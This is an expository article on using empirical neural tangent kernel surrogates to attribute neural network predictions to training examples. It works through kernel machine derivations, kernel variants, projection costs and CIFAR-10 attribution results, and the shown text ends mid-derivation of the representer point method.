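# Empirical neural tangent kernel surrogates for explaining network predictions

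## The tangent kernel and what a surrogate explanation claims

A trained neural network keeps only its parameters, often millions of numbers, and we can't read directly from them which training images led it to label a new photograph "dog". Training data attribution tries to recover this link by scoring each training example for its part in a particular output. One way to get these scores is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network and whose outputs are, by construction, sums over the training examples. If the surrogate's outputs nearly match the network's, its sums are a candidate explanation of what the network does.

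The surrogate here is a kernel machine, a model that predicts by comparing a new input with stored examples, using a similarity measure computed from the network itself. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, fitted such surrogates to image classifiers and to the language model BERT, and measured how closely they followed the original networks. The underlying mathematics mostly predates this work and needs little beyond the chain rule.

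### Networks, gradients and kernel machines

A network with parameters θ, collected in a single list, computes an output f(x; θ) for an input x. A classifier has one output per class, and the class's logit is the value of that output before it is converted to a probability. The argument is easiest to follow with a single output, so we consider only one logit for now.

The gradient ∇f(x; θ) has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the output on x changes as that parameter changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient depends on x because the same parameter change can affect the output differently on different inputs.

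Training lowers a loss, which measures how far the network's output on a training example is from the correct answer. For training example i, with input xᵢ, the loss derivative ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of that loss with respect to the output f(xᵢ; θ). If the loss is half the squared error, ℓ′ᵢ is the output minus the target, so it is negative when the output is too low. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class, so it is close to zero when the network is nearly certain of the correct class.

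A kernel machine makes predictions quite differently. It has a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that returns a similarity score for two inputs, and it holds on to its training data. Given a query x, it computes

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where αᵢ is a weight attached to training example i and b is a constant, the bias. (Some versions pass the result through a further function.) The kernel has to be an inner product: there must be some way of turning each input into a list of features such that K(x, x′) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Support vector machines are the best-known members of the family. For explanation the attraction is obvious, since every term of the sum except the bias belongs to one training example.

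### What one gradient step does

An input's gradient is itself a list of numbers, so it can serve as a list of features. The empirical tangent kernel is the kernel this choice produces:

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ), ∇f(x′; θ)⟩

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel and gave it its usual name. The empirical version is computed from an actual finite network at one checkpoint, meaning the parameters saved at one moment of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the kernel as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny parameter update. A large positive value means that a small change to θ that raises the output on x′ tends to raise the output on x as well. A negative value means that the change tends to lower the output on x, and a value of zero means that the two outputs are independent of each other to first order. The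 formula does not require a neural network, so Calder (2021), in *Gradient Kernel Regression*, calls it simply the gradient kernel. For a linear model, the gradient is the input itself, and the kernel is the ordinary dot product of two inputs.

The reason to care about this similarity and not some other comes out of a short derivation. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient of the total loss, scaled by a learning rate η. By the chain rule, example i's part of that gradient is ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), so

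Δθ = −η Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

If the step is small, the output on any input x moves by approximately the inner product of its gradient with the parameter change:

Δf(x) ≈ ⟨∇f(x; θ), Δθ⟩

Put the first line into the second and the gradients pair up into kernel values:

Δf(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The right-hand side is a kernel machine without a bias, with weights −ηℓ′ᵢ. Each training example changes the output on x by an amount that depends on the network's current error on that example and on how much the gradients for that example and for x overlap. The input x need not be in the training set. In stochastic training, each step uses a random batch, so the sum covers only that batch. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) handles this case by setting the terms for all other examples to zero.

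The formula can be checked by hand on the two-parameter network f(x) = θ₁θ₂x, with both parameters starting at 1 and a single training example with input 1 and target 3. The gradient at x is (θ₂x, θ₁x), so K(x, x′) = (θ₁² + θ₂²)xx′, which is 2xx′ at the start. The output on the training input is 1, and the loss derivative (for half the squared error) is −2. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formula predicts that the output at x = 5 will rise by 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2. The actual step takes both parameters to 1.02 and the output from 5 to 5.202, a rise of 0.202. The extra 0.002 is the second-order part, which shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The step also changes the kernel, since θ₁² + θ₂² is now slightly above 2. Once training has fitted the example, both parameters equal √3 and the kernel is 6xx′, three times its initial value.

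So the formula holds at each step, but the kernel may change from one step to the next. Domingos summed over all the steps to obtain what he called the path kernel, which has its own difficulties.

### Why a surrogate uses the kernel of the trained network

Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks in which each layer's contribution is scaled by one over the square root of its width. They proved that as the widths grow to infinity, the kernel at initialisation, which is random in a finite network, converges to a fixed formula that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters. The kernel then stays constant throughout training, provided that the nonlinearity is smooth enough and the total size of the training signal over the period remains bounded. Each hidden unit changes by a vanishing amount, but together these changes are enough for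 the lower layers to learn.

*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) shows that if the tangent kernel stays constant during training, one can solve for the network's whole evolution analytically, and training becomes kernel regression. If practical networks behaved like this, a single kernel, known before training, would be enough for every explanation.

In general, the kernel does not stay fixed during training, and whether it does depends on more than width. The later survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) limits the infinite-width result to networks "under certain parameterization" and notes that in the parameterization practitioners typically use, the initial kernel diverges as the network widens. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that the scale of the initial weights can determine whether a network trains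 like kernel regression or learns new representations, and that researchers have designed infinite-width scalings to preserve such learning. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also objects that a frozen kernel can hardly be the whole explanation of why deep learning works, because nothing that happens inside the network during training would affect how its outputs evolve.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how the kernel changes during training. They mainly studied ResNet20, a small convolutional image classifier, trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed fast in the first two or three epochs, then kept drifting at a slow, roughly constant rate, even in a run with a fixed learning rate. To test whether these changes were useful, they trained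 the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, which freezes the kernel, and continued training. Freezing after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than freezing at the start. Freezing somewhere between epoch 30 and epoch 90 essentially matched the fully trained network. The kernel after training therefore describes networks of this kind much better than the kernel at initialisation, which describes them poorly.

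Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, gave the name "after kernel" to the empirical tangent kernel computed at the end of training. He used initial and after kernels in support vector machines and compared their test errors on three two-class problems, averaging over ten training runs. The after kernel was much more accurate for fully connected networks on handwritten digits and for a convolutional network on cats against dogs. For the convolutional network on digits, the initial kernel was already fairly accurate. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an after kernel refitted to the same samples used to train the network comes very close to the network's accuracy. It also reports that after kernels keep improving as the training set grows, so they capture at least some of what the network learns from more data.

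I think Calder's experiments are compatible with Long's results, though they look at first like a counterexample. He trained a small convolutional network to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 and, at every epoch, fitted a regression on the current tangent kernel, rescaled so that every input has similarity 1 with itself. With random parameters, the network was right half the time, while the regression on its kernel was already right about 99% of the time. But ones and sevens are easy to separate, and the convolutional architecture alone may be enough to do it. On birds against cats, the kernel from random parameters did best and training made it worse, but there the random layers sat on top of a large network that had already been trained on other images.

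In Calder's results, the kernel of an untrained network classifies 99% of digits correctly, so high accuracy cannot show that a kernel describes a particular trained network. Two classifiers with equal accuracy may err on different images. Largely for this reason, Engel and colleagues reject test accuracy as a measure of agreement and compare outputs input by input instead. The better argument for using the after kernel in an explanation is that its features are gradients of the function one wants to explain. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, choose it because evaluating the gradients at the trained parameters "ties the kernel to the representation the model actually uses."

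That is a good reason, but not a proof. At the final checkpoint, the one-step formula describes the next step if training continued, but the steps that produced the network used other kernels. A surrogate built from the last kernel alone may therefore not reproduce the whole function, and the only way to find out is to compare its outputs with the network's.

### Two questions about one output

The surrogate's output on an input x is a sum with one term per training example. Engel and colleagues define an example's contribution as its term, which is the example's weight times its kernel value with x, plus an equal share of the bias. The weights, one for each example and class, come from a separate fit. The contributions add up exactly to the surrogate's logit, but they add up to the network's logit only to the extent that the two models agree.

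An explanation of this kind identifies a weighted sum over the training data that reproduces the output. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, call the requirement that the scores sum to the prediction the efficiency axiom. They also proved that a handful of other axioms force every score into the form αᵢK(xᵢ, x), where the weight αᵢ is the same for all queries and the similarity K(xᵢ, x) depends on the query. One of these axioms is that a training example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other. The axioms don't determine the kernel, however, and the weights may not be unique for a given kernel. If two training inputs are identical, shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the surrogate.

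The other question is older and probably closer to what people mean when they ask whether an example mattered. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask "how would the model's predictions change if we did not have this training point?" The answer is the removal effect, the change in the output after deleting the example and retraining. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of image models that recognise individual gorillas, treats this counterfactual as the canonical formulation of data attribution and lists decomposition into a sum as a second family of methods.

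The two answers can differ even when the surrogate is perfect. For example, the linear model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ has a constant tangent kernel, the dot product of the inputs, so its kernel surrogate is exact. Gradient descent from zero on two examples, A with input (1, 0) and target 1 and B with input (1, 1) and target 3, gives θ = (1, 2) and an output of 2 on the query (0, 1). Written as a kernel machine, the same model has weight −1 on A and 2 on B. The query's dot product is 0 with A and 1 with B, so A contributes 0 to the output and B contributes 2. If A is removed and the model is retrained from zero, gradient descent splits B's target evenly between the parameters, giving θ = (1.5, 1.5) and an output of 1.5. Removing A therefore lowers the output by a quarter even though A's contribution is zero, because fitting A requires θ₁ = 1, and fitting B then requires θ₂ = 2.

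Near-copies cause the opposite problem. If the training set contains a second copy of B, the two copies split the contribution, 1 each. Deleting either one leaves the output at 2, because the other copy has the same effect. Tailor and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of summing scores over a group of examples, which counts near-duplicates more than once and misses every interaction between examples.

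Koh and Liang's approximation to the removal effect, the influence function, places the inverse of the Hessian between two gradients instead of multiplying them directly. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal, and the example with A and B depends on this resistance. The approximation avoids retraining the model once per example, but it assumes a strictly convex loss and parameters at its minimum, and these assumptions don't hold for deep networks.

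The effect of removing an example is ambiguous too. Deep networks are trained from random starting values on random batches, so two runs on identical data can produce different models, and part of the change after deleting an example and retraining is due to chance. *MAGIC* (2025) therefore defines a separate problem, "single-model" data attribution, arguing that no method can use the dataset to predict variation that the dataset didn't cause.

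## Building the surrogate and dividing a prediction among training examples

### From a checkpoint to contributions

Engel and colleagues build a surrogate with ordinary statistical tools, starting from a trained classifier and its training data. One of their image networks is a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional classifier that another group had trained on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of animal and vehicle. For text, they took a pre-trained BERT, gave it a new last layer with two outputs, and trained all its layers for ten more epochs on CoLA, which has 9,515 training sentences labeled as grammatical or not. The final trained parameters are the checkpoint to explain, and they stay fixed from then on.

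The next step is to compute a kernel κ for every pair of training inputs. With N training examples, this gives an N × N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is κ(xᵢ, xⱼ). Each row lists one example's similarity to all N examples, and the surrogate treats that list as the example's features. The surrogate itself is a linear classifier on these features, with a weight W_{c,i} for every class c and training example i, and a bias b_c for every class:

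g_c(x) = Σᵢ W_{c,i} κ(x, xᵢ) + b_c

The outputs g_c(x) are the surrogate's logits. Softmax converts them to probabilities, as it does for the network's own logits, by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. An optimiser then adjusts the weights and biases to lower the cross-entropy loss over the same training set. On CIFAR-10, it fits 500,000 weights and ten biases.

The targets in this fit are the true labels, so the network affects the surrogate only through the kernel. Tsai and colleagues instead fit to the network's outputs. Engel and colleagues tried both methods on ResNet18 and BERT, and found that fitting to the labels gave closer agreement with the network for every kernel on BERT and most kernels on ResNet18. They speculate that the surrogate does better when it solves the same optimisation problem as the network did, but they didn't test this.

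To explain the prediction on a new input x, one computes its kernel value with each training example and reads off the contributions. For example i and the logit for class c, the contribution is

A_c(x, xᵢ) = W_{c,i} κ(x, xᵢ) + b_c / N

Suppose the training set consists of two photographs of dogs and two of cats. The weights for the dog logit are 0.8, 0.6, −0.9 and −0.3, the bias is 0.4, and the kernel values between the training images and a new photograph are 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing the bias equally gives each training image a share of 0.1.

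| Training image | Weight | Kernel value | Weight × kernel value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Dog 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Cat 1 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| Cat 2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Sum | | | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Dog 1 supplies almost all of the 0.85 logit because it has a large weight and closely resembles the new photograph. Dog 2 has three quarters of Dog 1's weight but resembles the photograph little, so it adds much less. Cat 1 has a negative weight and lowers the dog logit. Cat 2 also has a negative weight, but its contribution is positive because its share of the bias outweighs its kernel term. Every example gets the same share of the bias, so these shares can't change the order of the contributions, but they can flip the sign of a small one. With 50,000 training examples each share is tiny, but so are most kernel terms,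 and the sign of a contribution near zero is therefore not very informative.

The surrogate computes the cat logit from the same four kernel values, with different weights. If those weights are −0.5, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 and the bias is −0.1, the cat logit is −0.29 and the surrogate gives "dog" a probability of about 76%. Dog 1 contributes −0.475 to the cat logit. Together with its contribution to the dog logit, this widens the gap between the two logits by about 1.3, more than the whole gap of 1.14. Since the probability depends only on the gap, a list of contributions to the dog logit alone understates how much this image affects the surrogate's choice.

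### Several classes, one similarity score

The recipe needs one similarity score for each pair of inputs, but a classifier with C classes has C gradients for each input. Comparing two inputs gives a table of C × C inner products:

K_{cc′}(x, x′) = ⟨∇f_c(x; θ), ∇f_{c′}(x′; θ)⟩

The whole table is relevant to training. With several outputs, the formula for one small gradient step becomes

Δf_c(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ Σ_{c′} ℓ′_{i,c′} K_{cc′}(x, xᵢ)

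where ℓ′_{i,c′} is the loss derivative on example i with respect to its logit for class c′. The diagonal entries, where c and c′ are the same, describe how correcting the dog logit on a training image changes the dog logit on x. The off-diagonal entries describe how correcting the cat logit on that image changes the dog logit on x. There is no reason to expect these effects to be small, since the classes share all the parameters below the last layer.

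A surrogate could use the full table, with one weight α_{i,c′} per example and class, as many weights as W contains. Leaving out the bias, example i would then contribute Σ_{c′} α_{i,c′} K_{cc′}(x, xᵢ) to logit c. The full kernel matrix is hard to store because it has NC rows and NC columns, or 500,000 of each for CIFAR-10. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, put the storage at more than 1.8 terabytes, compared with about 18 gigabytes for a matrix with one number per pair of images. Engel and colleagues leave surrogates built on the full kernel to later work.

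Their preferred substitute is the trace kernel, which adds up the diagonal of the table:

K_tr(x, x′) = Σ_c K_{cc}(x, x′)

This is the same as joining an input's C gradients end to end and taking one inner product between the two long lists, so the result is still a valid kernel. It omits the off-diagonal entries and doesn't show which class an overlap belongs to. A pair of images whose gradients overlap only for the dog logit can get the same score as a pair whose gradients overlap only for the truck logit. The surrogate therefore uses the same N similarity scores for every class, and any difference between its dog and truck logits must come from the fitted weights.

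The pseudo kernel goes further and takes a single gradient per input, that of the summed logits:

K_ps(x, x′) = (1/C) ⟨∇Σ_c f_c(x; θ), ∇Σ_c f_c(x′; θ)⟩

Expanding the product shows that the pseudo kernel adds up all C² entries of the table and divides by C, although Engel and colleagues describe it, like the trace kernel, as a sum over the diagonal. Positive and negative entries can therefore cancel. Take a network with two classes and two parameters. At x, the gradients of its two logits are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and at x′ they are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The trace kernel is 4 + 4 = 8. The summed gradients are (0, 2) and (0, 0), so the pseudo kernel is 0. At both inputs, the logits depend strongly on the first parameter, which raises one logit while lowering the other. This kind of change moves the softmax probabilities, and the pseudo kernel misses it entirely.

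The justification for the pseudo kernel comes from wide networks with random parameters. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that in a fully connected network of width n, under a standard random initialisation, the C × C table is close to one with the same number in every diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. The pseudo kernel approximates that number, with a relative error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Other researchers had already relied on this structure when they computed the kernel for one logit and assumed the other logits would give the same value.

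The proof covers only the moment before training starts. In experiments with four architectures on CIFAR-10, Mohamadi and colleagues found that the tables of practical networks were "very far from being diagonal". During training, the pseudo kernel also moved further from the full kernel by several measures, including the overall size of the difference between the two matrices. The predictions of regressions with the two kernels nevertheless converged, and after 50 epochs they were almost identical in tests with 1,000 training images and 500 test images. The pseudo kernel was more accurate in nearly every comparison. Mohamadi and colleagues have not proved why this happens, but they suggest that the simpler kernel may act as a form of regularisation because it leaves out interactions between classes that are hard to estimate.

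That result is more useful for prediction than for explanation, because two kernel machines with the same outputs can divide those outputs quite differently among the training examples.

### The last layer and the layers below it

The tangent kernel is a sum over parameters, so it splits into one part per layer. The last layer's part is especially simple. Suppose that this layer multiplies the final activations h(x) by a weight vector v_c for each class, so that f_c(x) = ⟨v_c, h(x)⟩. The gradient of the dog logit with respect to the dog weights is h(x), and with respect to every other class's weights it is zero. The last layer therefore adds ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩ to each diagonal entry of the table and nothing to the others:

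K_{cc′}(x, x′) = v_cᵀ H(x, x′) v_{c′} + ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩ if c = c′

K_{cc′}(x, x′) = v_cᵀ H(x, x′) v_{c′} otherwise

Here H(x, x′) is the tangent kernel of the final activations themselves, a matrix that carries everything the earlier layers' parameters add.

The last-layer kernel is the inner product ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩. Computing it requires no gradients, only one forward pass per input. Engel and colleagues include it partly to find out whether this small part of the trace kernel can replace the whole. It might, since the network's logits are an exact linear function of h(x). But a layer that compresses its input can lose information that doesn't help classify a photograph and would still help trace it to particular training images. When a classifier trains until its loss is very small, the final activations also tend to become nearly identical for all images of a class, an effect known as neural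 collapse. Engel and colleagues expect the last-layer kernel of such a network to give a photograph a high similarity to every training image in its predicted class, so it would barely distinguish among those images.

They also compared the training images that each kernel ranks as most similar to a given test image. To their surprise, many of the images that the pseudo kernel picked (in a compressed version) were ones that the last-layer kernel picked too. The split by layers suggests a reason. If s is the sum of the weight vectors v_c over all classes, then

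K_ps(x, x′) = (1/C) sᵀ H(x, x′) s + ⟨h(x), h(x′)⟩

so the earlier layers enter the pseudo kernel only through s. The cross-entropy gradient for v_c on training example i is (p_c − z_c) h(xᵢ), where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and z_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1 and so do the targets, which means that these gradients cancel when summed over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes s. Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, can only make s smaller.

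In a trained network, the trace kernel weights the earlier layers by the class vectors that training has produced, while the pseudo kernel weights them by what remains of the random initialisation. The last-layer part may therefore well dominate the pseudo kernel. This argument doesn't apply exactly to the BERT models, because their optimiser, AdamW, rescales each parameter's gradient separately, which breaks the cancellation.

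The embedding kernel uses activations from many layers, not just the last. It adds up ⟨h_ℓ(x), h_ℓ(x′)⟩ over a chosen set of layers ℓ and then normalises the total. Its relation to the tangent kernel is easiest to see in a fully connected layer. The gradient of a logit with respect to that layer's weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the activations a(x) coming into the layer and the derivatives δ_c(x) of the logit with respect to the layer's outputs. The layer's part of the diagonal entry is then

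⟨a(x), a(x′)⟩ × ⟨δ_c(x), δ_c(x′)⟩

The embedding kernel includes only the inner products of activations and omits the factor that depends on how the layer's outputs affect the logit. For example, two photographs with the same background colour may produce very similar activations in an early layer, even if those activations hardly affect whether the network answers "dog".

Engel and colleagues' examples fit this account. For a test photograph of a puppy against a pink background, many of the training images that the embedding kernel ranked highest were pink in the centre, whereas those the trace kernel ranked highest were mostly of dogs looking out of the picture. They caution that the sensitivity to backgrounds may come from the layers they sampled. It isn't obvious what counts as a layer in a network with branches, and they chose the sampling points as a compromise between completeness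 and computing time.

### Normalisation, projection and cost

Engel and colleagues don't use the trace kernel in its raw form. They divide it by the lengths of the two joined gradient lists:

κ(x, x′) = K_tr(x, x′) / √(K_tr(x, x) K_tr(x′, x′))

The result is the cosine of the angle between the lists and lies between −1 and 1. Normalisation removes the effect of the gradients' length, and this can change which training examples look most similar. Suppose the query's gradient list is (1, 0), and two training examples have the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (10, 10). The second example has the larger raw inner product with the query (10 against 0.9), but the first has the larger cosine (0.99 against 0.71).

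They normalise for mostly practical reasons. Earlier work on attribution had suggested that training examples with very long gradients could otherwise dominate the kernel, and cosine similarity had done best in another comparison. Calder rescaled his kernel in the same way because the raw kernel matrix becomes ill-conditioned as gradient descent proceeds, so small changes in the data can produce large changes in the fitted weights. The cosine form is much more stable.

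Normalisation rescales the weights, but it also changes the family of functions the surrogate belongs to. A weight can absorb the length of its own training example's gradient, which is fixed, whereas the length of the query's gradient varies between queries and divides the whole weighted sum. The formula for a gradient step uses raw inner products, so it gives no direct argument for normalising. The case for it therefore rests on agreement with the network, which was closer with normalisation in Engel and colleagues' tests.

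Random projection reduces the number of entries in each gradient before any gradients are compared. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which has K rows and one column per parameter. The matrix entries are either drawn from a standard normal distribution or set to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Engel and colleagues use K = 10,240 throughout, which shrinks each gradient in their 820,394-parameter network to about an eightieth of its original size. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such projections nearly preserve the geometry of a set of vectors when K is large enough. For a single pair of gradients, the typical error in the cosine is at most about 1/√K, or 0.01 here.

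The projected trace kernel applies the projection matrix to each of an input's C gradients, then sums over the classes. The projected pseudo kernel applies it to the gradient of the summed logits. On ResNet18 and BERT, Engel and colleagues measured the gap between the exact and projected trace kernels for each pair of inputs and found that larger gaps were exponentially rarer. They know of no proof that this pattern must hold, and they expect the required K to depend on the sizes of the model and dataset. A projected pseudo kernel has only 10,240 features to describe 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so many different sets of weights on those images give exactly the same outputs.

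For ResNet18, the trace kernel over CIFAR-10 took 389 GPU hours to compute, its projected version 1.12 hours, and the projected pseudo kernel 7.4 minutes. For BERT the figures were 1,200 hours, 22 minutes and 12 minutes. Since the time for both trace kernels grows with the number of classes, Engel and colleagues recommend the projected trace kernel when there are few outputs and say that the projected pseudo kernel may be the only feasible choice when there are many. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) instead speeds up the exact calculation, often by orders of magnitude, by exploiting the structure of the derivatives within each layer. In *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) replace the training set with a much smaller distilled one that induces the same tangent space. This cuts the number of gradient calculations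 by a factor of 20 to 100, and they report savings of up to five orders of magnitude when they combine it with projection. Calder gave weights to only a random 100 of his 1,000 training images. Methods that shrink the data limit attribution, because a surrogate can divide its prediction only among the inputs in its sum. Training examples outside a random subset get no contribution, and the contributions in a distilled surrogate would belong to the distilled inputs, not the original examples.

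### Contributions on CIFAR-10

Engel and colleagues plotted how the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images contributed to predictions for a selection of test images, using the ResNet18 and its trace-kernel surrogate. In most cases, the training images of a class contributed positively to the logit for that class and negatively to the logits for the others. For a silver car, which the network classified correctly with high confidence, the car images as a group raised the car logit and lowered the other nine.

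Within each class, the contributions were spread across many training images. In every plot for the trace kernel, each class's mean contribution lay inside the middle half of its contributions, so a few extreme values did not determine the mean. There were outliers, such as a few frog and horse images that contributed positively to the prediction for one test image, although the mean contributions of their classes were slightly negative. But Engel and colleagues never saw a small number of training images dominate a prediction, because the largest individual contributions were small compared with the combined effect of thousands of ordinary images.

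Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so if the dog images together add 5 to the dog logit, each adds 0.001 on average. If the top five images each add ten times that, they contribute 0.05 in total, and showing only those five would leave out 99% of the class's contribution. Engel and colleagues conclude that showing only the highest-ranked images, without the distribution they come from, is "potentially misleading as a form of explanation". They also consider the usual assumption behind explanation by example, that a few training examples account for a prediction, to be misguided.

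Totals by class can also explain mistakes that a list of similar images would not. For example, the network classified an inflatable boat as a frog. In the surrogate, cat images contributed more to the cat logit than images of any other class did to their own, but negative contributions from the other classes lowered the cat logit enough to leave the frog logit highest. The surrogate therefore explains the answer "frog" without relying on a strong similarity to frogs.

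However, the contributions explain the network's prediction only as well as the surrogate matches the network. For example, the network correctly classified a photograph of a horse and its handler in front of a trailer as "horse", with "truck" a close second, but the trace-kernel surrogate classified it as "truck". The contributions for that image exactly break down the surrogate's prediction, which differs from the network's.

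In some plots, Engel and colleagues show only the training images of the class whose logit they are explaining, and divide the total contribution of all the other images evenly among those shown. In the four-image example, the two cats contribute −0.19 in total, so each dog would receive −0.095, and the plot would show contributions of 0.725 and 0.125. The sum is still 0.85, but the reader can no longer see that Cat 1 lowered the logit more than Dog 2 raised it. Every dog's contribution shifts by the same amount, so the spread of contributions within the class doesn't change.

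Engel and colleagues also display the five training images most similar to a test image, ranked by kernel value without the weights. One test photograph, which the network misclassified as a horse, shows a person sitting on the nose of an aeroplane, and many of the images that the trace kernel ranked highest show people riding horses. This doesn't establish that those images caused the mistake, because the surrogate multiplies each kernel value by a weight, which may be small or negative. They say that such displays aren't tied directly to the surrogate and leave room for interpretation.

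It is hard to judge how far the finding of spread-out contributions extends, because the plots cover only about a dozen test images and a single ResNet18. Checking whether the mean lies in the middle half is also a loose test. It rules out a handful of enormous values, but it doesn't give the share of a logit that comes from a small group such as the top 1% of training images. Near-copies could also hide a concentrated effect by splitting a contribution between them, and several of the training images most similar to the silver car appear to be the same picture with different crops.

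The kernel itself accounts for some of the spread, and Engel and colleagues think cosine normalisation is responsible. When they left the trace kernel unnormalised, the middle half of the contributions occupied a much narrower range, and they saw the same difference between normalised and unnormalised kernels in general. Their explanation is plausible because, with raw inner products, a training example with a very long gradient can have a huge kernel value with many queries, while most other examples have values near zero. With cosines, no kernel value can exceed 1, so an example's term can't exceed the size of its weight.

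This weakens the conclusion that the bulk of a class drives the network's predictions, because the same network's prediction looks more evenly shared among training examples with one kernel than with the other. The normalised surrogate's closer agreement with the network is a reason to prefer its breakdown, but that agreement concerns the total prediction, not how it is divided among examples. The division also depends on the type of surrogate. A support vector machine, for instance, gives zero weight to every training example that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. Engel and colleagues suggest trying a surrogate that predicts from an input's nearest neighbours under the kernel, which might recover an explanation based on a few examples. However, the method itself would guarantee a short list, since such a model uses only a fixed number of neighbours.

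## Where the weights come from and when the sum is exact

Engel and colleagues get their weights from a separate fit, and a different fit could have divided the same logit differently among the training examples. Some networks need no fit because their trained parameters are a weighted sum of the training gradients. For these networks, the contributions computed at a single checkpoint add up to the network's output, and the weights are loss derivatives up to a constant.

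### The offset in the linear expansion

Let θ* be the parameters at the checkpoint. For parameters θ close to θ*, the output is approximately linear in θ:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + ∇f(x; θ*)·(θ − θ*)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

f(x; θ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ*)·θ + [f(x; θ*) − ∇f(x; θ*)·θ*]

The first term is a linear model whose features are the gradients. If θ is a weighted sum of the training gradients, Σᵢ αᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ*), this term becomes Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), which is a kernel machine. The term in brackets is the offset. Unlike the bias of a kernel machine, it varies with the input, and it is not attributed to any training example.

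The offset can be as large in magnitude as the output. For the network f(x) = abx, with parameters a and b, the gradient is (bx, ax), so ∇f·θ is 2abx and the offset is −abx.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) builds an attribution method on the same expansion. It treats the trained network as a logistic regression on its gradients, with the offset as a known constant for each example. The offset never has to be computed because it enters the scores only through the predicted probability, which is taken from the network. The method is designed to predict how an output changes when the training set changes, so the constant cancels, but it would not cancel in a sum that has to equal the output.

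The sum is therefore exact only if the trained parameters are a weighted sum of training gradients and the offset is zero or a known multiple of the output.

### Infinite width: the initial function remains

In the infinite-width limit where the tangent kernel stays constant, one can expand around the initial parameters θ₀ instead. Every training step adds a combination of training gradients, and in this limit the gradients don't change, so θ − θ₀ is a weighted sum of them. The trained network is then

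f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where f₀ is the function the network computed before training. After training to zero squared error, the weights are the ones that make the sum equal yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ) at every training input, where yᵢ is the target. So the random initial function affects the prediction directly and also changes the weights.

The model f(x) = θx, trained on one example with input 1 and target 2, ends at f(x) = 2x whether θ starts at 0 or 0.5. At x = 1, the example contributes 2 to the prediction in the first case and 1.5 in the second, where the initial function contributes the other 0.5.

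*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) derives closed-form predictions of this kind for wide classifiers and simulates trained networks by sampling f₀ from its known Gaussian distribution. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) shows that an infinitely wide network trained on the soft-margin loss follows the same path as a support vector machine that uses the network's tangent kernel, if both start from the same output. With a penalty on the parameters, the matching kernel machine is kernel ridge regression for squared error and regularised logistic regression for logistic loss. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) extends the kernel form to finite width with a "trained NTK", the sum of a term that depends on training and one that does not.

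### A last layer trained with weight decay

Practical networks learn features, so the gradients at θ₀ are of little use for explaining them. But the output of almost any classifier is exactly linear in the last layer's weights, and *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses this to get an exact sum at the final checkpoint.

The logit for class c is ⟨v_c, h(x)⟩, where h(x) are the final activations and v_c is the weight vector for the class. Suppose that training minimises the average loss over N examples plus λ Σ_c ‖v_c‖². At a stationary point, the derivative with respect to v_c is zero:

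(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ′_{i,c} h(xᵢ) + 2λ v_c = 0

Solving for v_c and taking the inner product with h(x) gives

f_c(x) = Σᵢ α_{i,c} ⟨h(xᵢ), h(x)⟩, with α_{i,c} = −ℓ′_{i,c} / (2λN)

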